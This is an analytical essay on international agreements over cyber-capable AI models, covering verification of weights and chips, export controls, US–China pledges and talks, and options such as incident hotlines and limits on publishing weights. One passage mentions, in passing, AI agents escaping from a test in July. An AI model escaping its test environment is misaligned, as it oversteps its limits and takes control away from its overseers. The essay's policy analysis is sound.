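A foreign ministry with only two technicians would be safer if other countries' intelligence services agreed not to hack it. Since 2013 governments have made several agreements about hacking, but most are voluntary and all are hard to check. Cyber-capable models make checking even harder because an agreement would have to limit files.

### What an inspector could check

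Arms inspectors mostly count objects. Under New START, a nuclear treaty that took effect in 2011, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year and compare the missiles there with a declared list. Counting works because a long-range missile is large, takes a long time to build and can't be in two places at once.

An inspector could confirm that a declared copy of a model's weights was genuine by computing its hash, but could never show that a government had no other copies. Weights can be stored in any number of places, and Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes fit on a portable drive. Exploits are much smaller files and even easier to hide.

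Banning only models built for attack wouldn't help much, since general models can be used for attack too. To check how a government was using a general model, an inspector would have to read what it had asked the model to do. Those records would reveal the networks the government was spying on and the software flaws it knew about. Unlike a missile, which is just as useful after an inspection, a secret flaw loses much of its value once a rival has read about it.

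Without inspections, an agreement depends on victims noticing a violation and working out who did it. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack almost five years later. The United States and Britain were quicker to blame Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017, but still took eight months. Security companies are even quicker (CrowdStrike linked the October 2026 campaign to a known group within weeks), but an accused government can dismiss a company's opinion. Attackers also plant false clues. The program that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces of North Korean tools, but American prosecutors later charged Russians with the attack.

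Large data centres are easier to check. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, along with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that training chips should keep occasional records of the weights they were working on. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and compare their records with the training runs the owner had declared. If a share f of a country's declared chips is working on a secret run, and inspectors check s chips, the chance that they find at least one of them is

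1 − (1 − f)^s

If a training run uses 5% of the listed chips, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors would need about 187,000 checks to have the same chance of finding one of the 16 chips running a copy of Kimi K3 among a million others. Smuggled chips would not be on the list. Checking chips could therefore reveal a large training run, but not how well the resulting model attacks software, who has a copy or what they use it for.

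### Wassenaar's control on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and sensitive civilian goods, which each member then controls under its own export law. It had 41 members in 2013 and gained a 42nd, India, in 2017. Russia is a member. China and Israel are not, although Israel applies the lists. Every member must agree to any change to the lists, and each government decides for itself whether to allow a sale.

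In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for *intrusion software* to their export control list. They defined this as software that evades detection or defeats a computer's protections in order to take data or run someone else's commands. They listed the systems that generate, operate or deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

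The control on technology also affected defenders. A researcher who reports a flaw often sends the vendor an explanation of how it works and code that demonstrates it. If the vendor is abroad, that could count as exporting technology for intrusion software. When BIS proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015, it received almost 300 comments, many of them raising this problem. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. The United States went back to the other members, who in December 2017 exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to cyber incidents. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

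The controls had some effect on companies inside the group. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware maker Hacking Team. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. But a customer refused by an Italian or German company could still look for a supplier elsewhere.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's control on intrusion software fits cyber-capable models badly. It applies to software "specially designed" for intrusion, which a general model isn't. Wassenaar's lists also exempt software in the public domain, and that exemption would probably cover open weights. The members could change this only with Russia's agreement, and the change would not bind China.

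### The pledge of 2015

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such hacking. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. American officials had already signalled that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, so Xi had a concrete reason to agree.

The thefts seemed to fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye estimated that break-ins by groups based in China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But much of the drop came before the pledge, after the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014 and while Xi was reorganising the armed forces. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it noticed, so its count would have fallen if hackers had become better at avoiding detection.

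In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with breaking into companies that manage other firms' networks. The prosecutors said the campaign began in about 2014. If they were right, some of the theft went on throughout the period when China appeared to be complying.

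Sceptics say China kept its promise only while it was convenient. Advocates can reply that even a temporary fall in theft was worthwhile, since the United States gave up almost nothing for the pledge. That seems right, but the threat of sanctions may have done more than the promise to reduce theft. By late 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to lose by breaking its word.

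Whether a break-in violated the pledge also depended on its motive, which a victim can't see. One target in the October 2026 campaign was a drug company, and the break-in alone doesn't show whether the data was meant for a ministry or for a Chinese competitor.

### UN norms and the Pall Mall Process

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms of state behaviour. Under these norms, for example, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers operate from their territory. They should also encourage people to report security flaws responsibly and try to stop malicious tools from spreading. The UN General Assembly endorsed the norms by consensus on 23 December 2015, the same day hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine.

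The norms apply to every UN member but are voluntary, and no court or inspector enforces them. They are mainly useful because they let a victim accuse an attacker of breaking rules it has accepted. The norm on infrastructure has a large gap, because it covers damage but not preparation for it. In 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a war. China denied it. Even if the agencies were right, it isn't clear that China had broken the norm.

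In July 2025 UN members agreed to replace a series of temporary working groups with a permanent one, the Global Mechanism, which is open to all members and decides by consensus. It takes over a directory, launched in 2024, that more than 100 governments can use to find the right official to call about a cyber incident.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with companies that sell hacking tools and services. About 25 states signed its first declaration. In April 2025, more than 20 states endorsed a voluntary code of practice, promising to supervise their own agencies' use of these tools and to be more careful about whom they buy from. Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, did not sign the first declaration, and neither did China or Russia.

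The process has some force because its signatories are also customers, so a company that wants to sell to Britain or France has a reason to turn down a buyer with a bad record. Cheap models could weaken this influence, because an agency that can write its own exploits has less need to buy them. But commercial vendors still offer support, testing and tools that work on many phones at once, so the market is unlikely to disappear soon.

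### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The American-Chinese talks of 2026 dealt first with warnings about AI accidents. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two sides proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that week the two countries' presidents agreed to set up the incident channel and an AI dialogue. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

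Progress after that was slow. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had talked at a technical level but there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*). Bessent sounded more positive at about the same time, saying that the countries were establishing a direct channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But shortly before the Shenzhen summit, VOA (2026), an American government broadcaster, relayed a Reuters report that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that the two governments mostly relied on senior officials contacting each other directly. As of 17 November, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

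The presidents met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi told Trump that their countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026). On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He did not explain what these would be or when officials would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes.

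Bessent also told CNBC that day that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. President Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons (Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

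A rule requiring human control would hardly affect espionage. A person still directed the October campaign, and that might well satisfy the rule if it covered such operations.

The results announced from Shenzhen did not include the start of the incident channel. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Even a working channel between governments is useful only if they have information to share. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no American federal law requires AI developers to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling regulators about them. China's government can order companies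 to hand over almost anything, but several ministries and agencies share the responsibility, and many of the best technical experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to a model.

### An agreement among suppliers

On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American-led programme on AI supply chains. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text.

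The signatories agree on what needs protection, including chips, the means of making them, and the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry depends on. Their definition of sensitive technology includes software and knowledge whose theft would give a hostile party a military or intelligence advantage. This could cover model weights, though they don't mention weights by name. They promise to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own rules. Five proposed working groups are supposed to work out the details.

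This is an agreement among suppliers and hosts of AI technology, and it doesn't require any of them to stop hacking. It is easier to check than a promise of restraint, because two governments can compare customs records for a shipment of chips. It is also easier to keep, because the members mostly want the same thing. Its weakness is that important countries haven't signed, including the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, which makes most of the most advanced chips. Of the five countries where BIS began requiring licences in November because of the risk of diversion, only Singapore has signed.

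China's official objection was mild. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said China opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI, VOA reports. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain. The summit went ahead despite the declaration. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). That seems a fair description, since Washington signed the declaration and went to Shenzhen in the same week.

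### Four agreements compared

Governments could agree to more than a hotline. The table compares four possible agreements by what the parties could check about one another and by what changes when ten states take part instead of two.

| Agreement | What others can check | What stays hidden | With ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Whether someone answers | Whether the warning is complete | 45 pairs of states instead of one |
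| Restraint towards critical infrastructure | Damage, after it happens | Access that an attacker saves for later | More suspects after each attack |
| Shared testing before release | The scores, if they can run the model | Models that a government keeps to itself | Lower cost for each state, more chances of a leak |
| Limits on publishing weights | Whether weights are public | Copies passed privately to allies | One state that refuses can undo the limit |

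Which states an agreement has to cover depends on what it restricts. A limit on publishing weights has to cover the states whose developers can train a leading model, which in 2026 means the United States and China. An agreement not to attack infrastructure has to cover every state that can run such a model, a much larger group. The United States and China could still settle the publication of leading weights between them, but their restraint alone would no longer keep the world's power grids safe.

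**Warning of incidents.** The parties can test a hotline by calling it, as the operators of the line between Washington and Moscow do every hour, but a test call doesn't show that anyone will answer in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. A government may ignore a call because it thinks silence puts pressure on the other side. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular contact would at least make a refusal to answer more noticeable.

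A sceptic might also worry that a government caught inside a foreign power company could falsely claim that a developer's AI agents had escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July. The victim can check part of this claim by asking that government to stop the intrusion at once and hand over the developer's logs. The government could forge the logs, but it would still lose its access by stopping the intrusion.

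Ten states would need 45 separate lines for each pair to warn each other directly, so the UN directory is a better model. The harder problem is that a warning can help attackers. If escaped agents used an unknown flaw, a useful warning has to identify it, and every government that receives the warning can then use the flaw until there is a patch. Warning nine rivals is therefore riskier than warning one. The state giving the warning could instead tell the vendor first and give the other governments only the signs of an intrusion to look for.

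**Restraint towards critical infrastructure.** Rubio said in November that each government would always act in its own interest. Advocates of restraint can accept this, because a state that attacks a rival's grid risks an attack on its own. The threat of retaliation works only if the victim knows who attacked it.

Suppose a victim's suspects are the other capable states and one criminal group, all equally likely at first. With two capable states that makes two suspects, and with ten it makes ten. If the evidence fits the main suspect r times as well as it fits any of the others, the chance that the main suspect did it is

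r / (r + S − 1)

where S is the number of suspects. To be 90% sure, the victim needs r = 9 with two suspects and r = 81 with ten. Evidence that would justify a response in a world of two capable states may therefore be too weak in a world of ten. Real suspects are not equally likely, and a country in the middle of a dispute with one neighbour will have a good idea where to look. But this also gives a third state an opportunity to attack and let the neighbour take the blame.

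An agreement on cyberattacks would be more useful if it covered preparing an attack as well as causing damage. An intruder in a water company's control system, where there is little worth reading, is better evidence of a violation than an intruder in a ministry's email. The victim still has to find the intruder, which took Volt Typhoon's victims years.

**Shared testing before release** could mean exchanging methods, which Bessent said he expected, or letting foreign testers try the model itself. Exchanging methods needs little trust but carries a risk, because a realistic test network is also a good place to train a model to attack networks. A government would have to hold back its best tests or accept that the other side might train its models on them.

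Access to the model gives stronger evidence. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, so such testing is possible between rivals. Once the weights are public, anyone can repeat the test on them. With a closed model, outsiders can't easily tell whether customers get the version that was tested. An agreement about releases also doesn't cover a model that an intelligence service trains for its own use.

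Neither the United States nor China is well prepared to do much of this. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, yet CAISI's yearly budget is only $15 million, according to Delo. Britain's AISI has nearly $90 million, although British developers released only one such model. China has no central institute for AI safety. A testing institute shared by ten states would save money and give countries without frontier developers access to results they couldn't produce themselves. It would also let people from all ten governments see what an unreleased model can do, and some of them would presumably report to their intelligence services.

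**Limits on publishing weights.** Publication is the easiest of these acts to detect, since the weights are released for people to download. But once they have been downloaded, publication can't be undone. The agreement would have to rely on each government's control over its own developers, and on what the other side could withhold afterwards, such as chips or trade.

An agreement to limit open-weight releases would require China to give up more than the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and give China's companies users all over the world. China would therefore want something in return. But the Chinese government may also want limits for its own reasons. Delo reports that the government has sent officials to the country's AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. China's draft export rules would give open-source releases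 automatic licences, which the government could stop issuing.

Each new state that can train a leading model makes such a limit more fragile. If every party has a 5% chance of abandoning the limit in a given year, it has a 90% chance of lasting the year with two parties and a 60% chance with ten. The temptation to abandon it also grows, because the only developer publishing a strong model gets all the users who want one. Countries that depend on open weights would have good reason to encourage a defector, and might see the limit as a deal between two powers to keep the best tools for themselves.

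Governments would find it easier to accept a fixed delay in publishing a model's weights than a ban. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Two governments could agree to make developers wait three months between first offering a model as a hosted service and publishing its weights, and give software vendors early access during that time. Both dates are public, so anyone could check whether a developer had waited. Poorer countries would still get the model, but vendors would first have three months to use it to search their own code for vulnerabilities.
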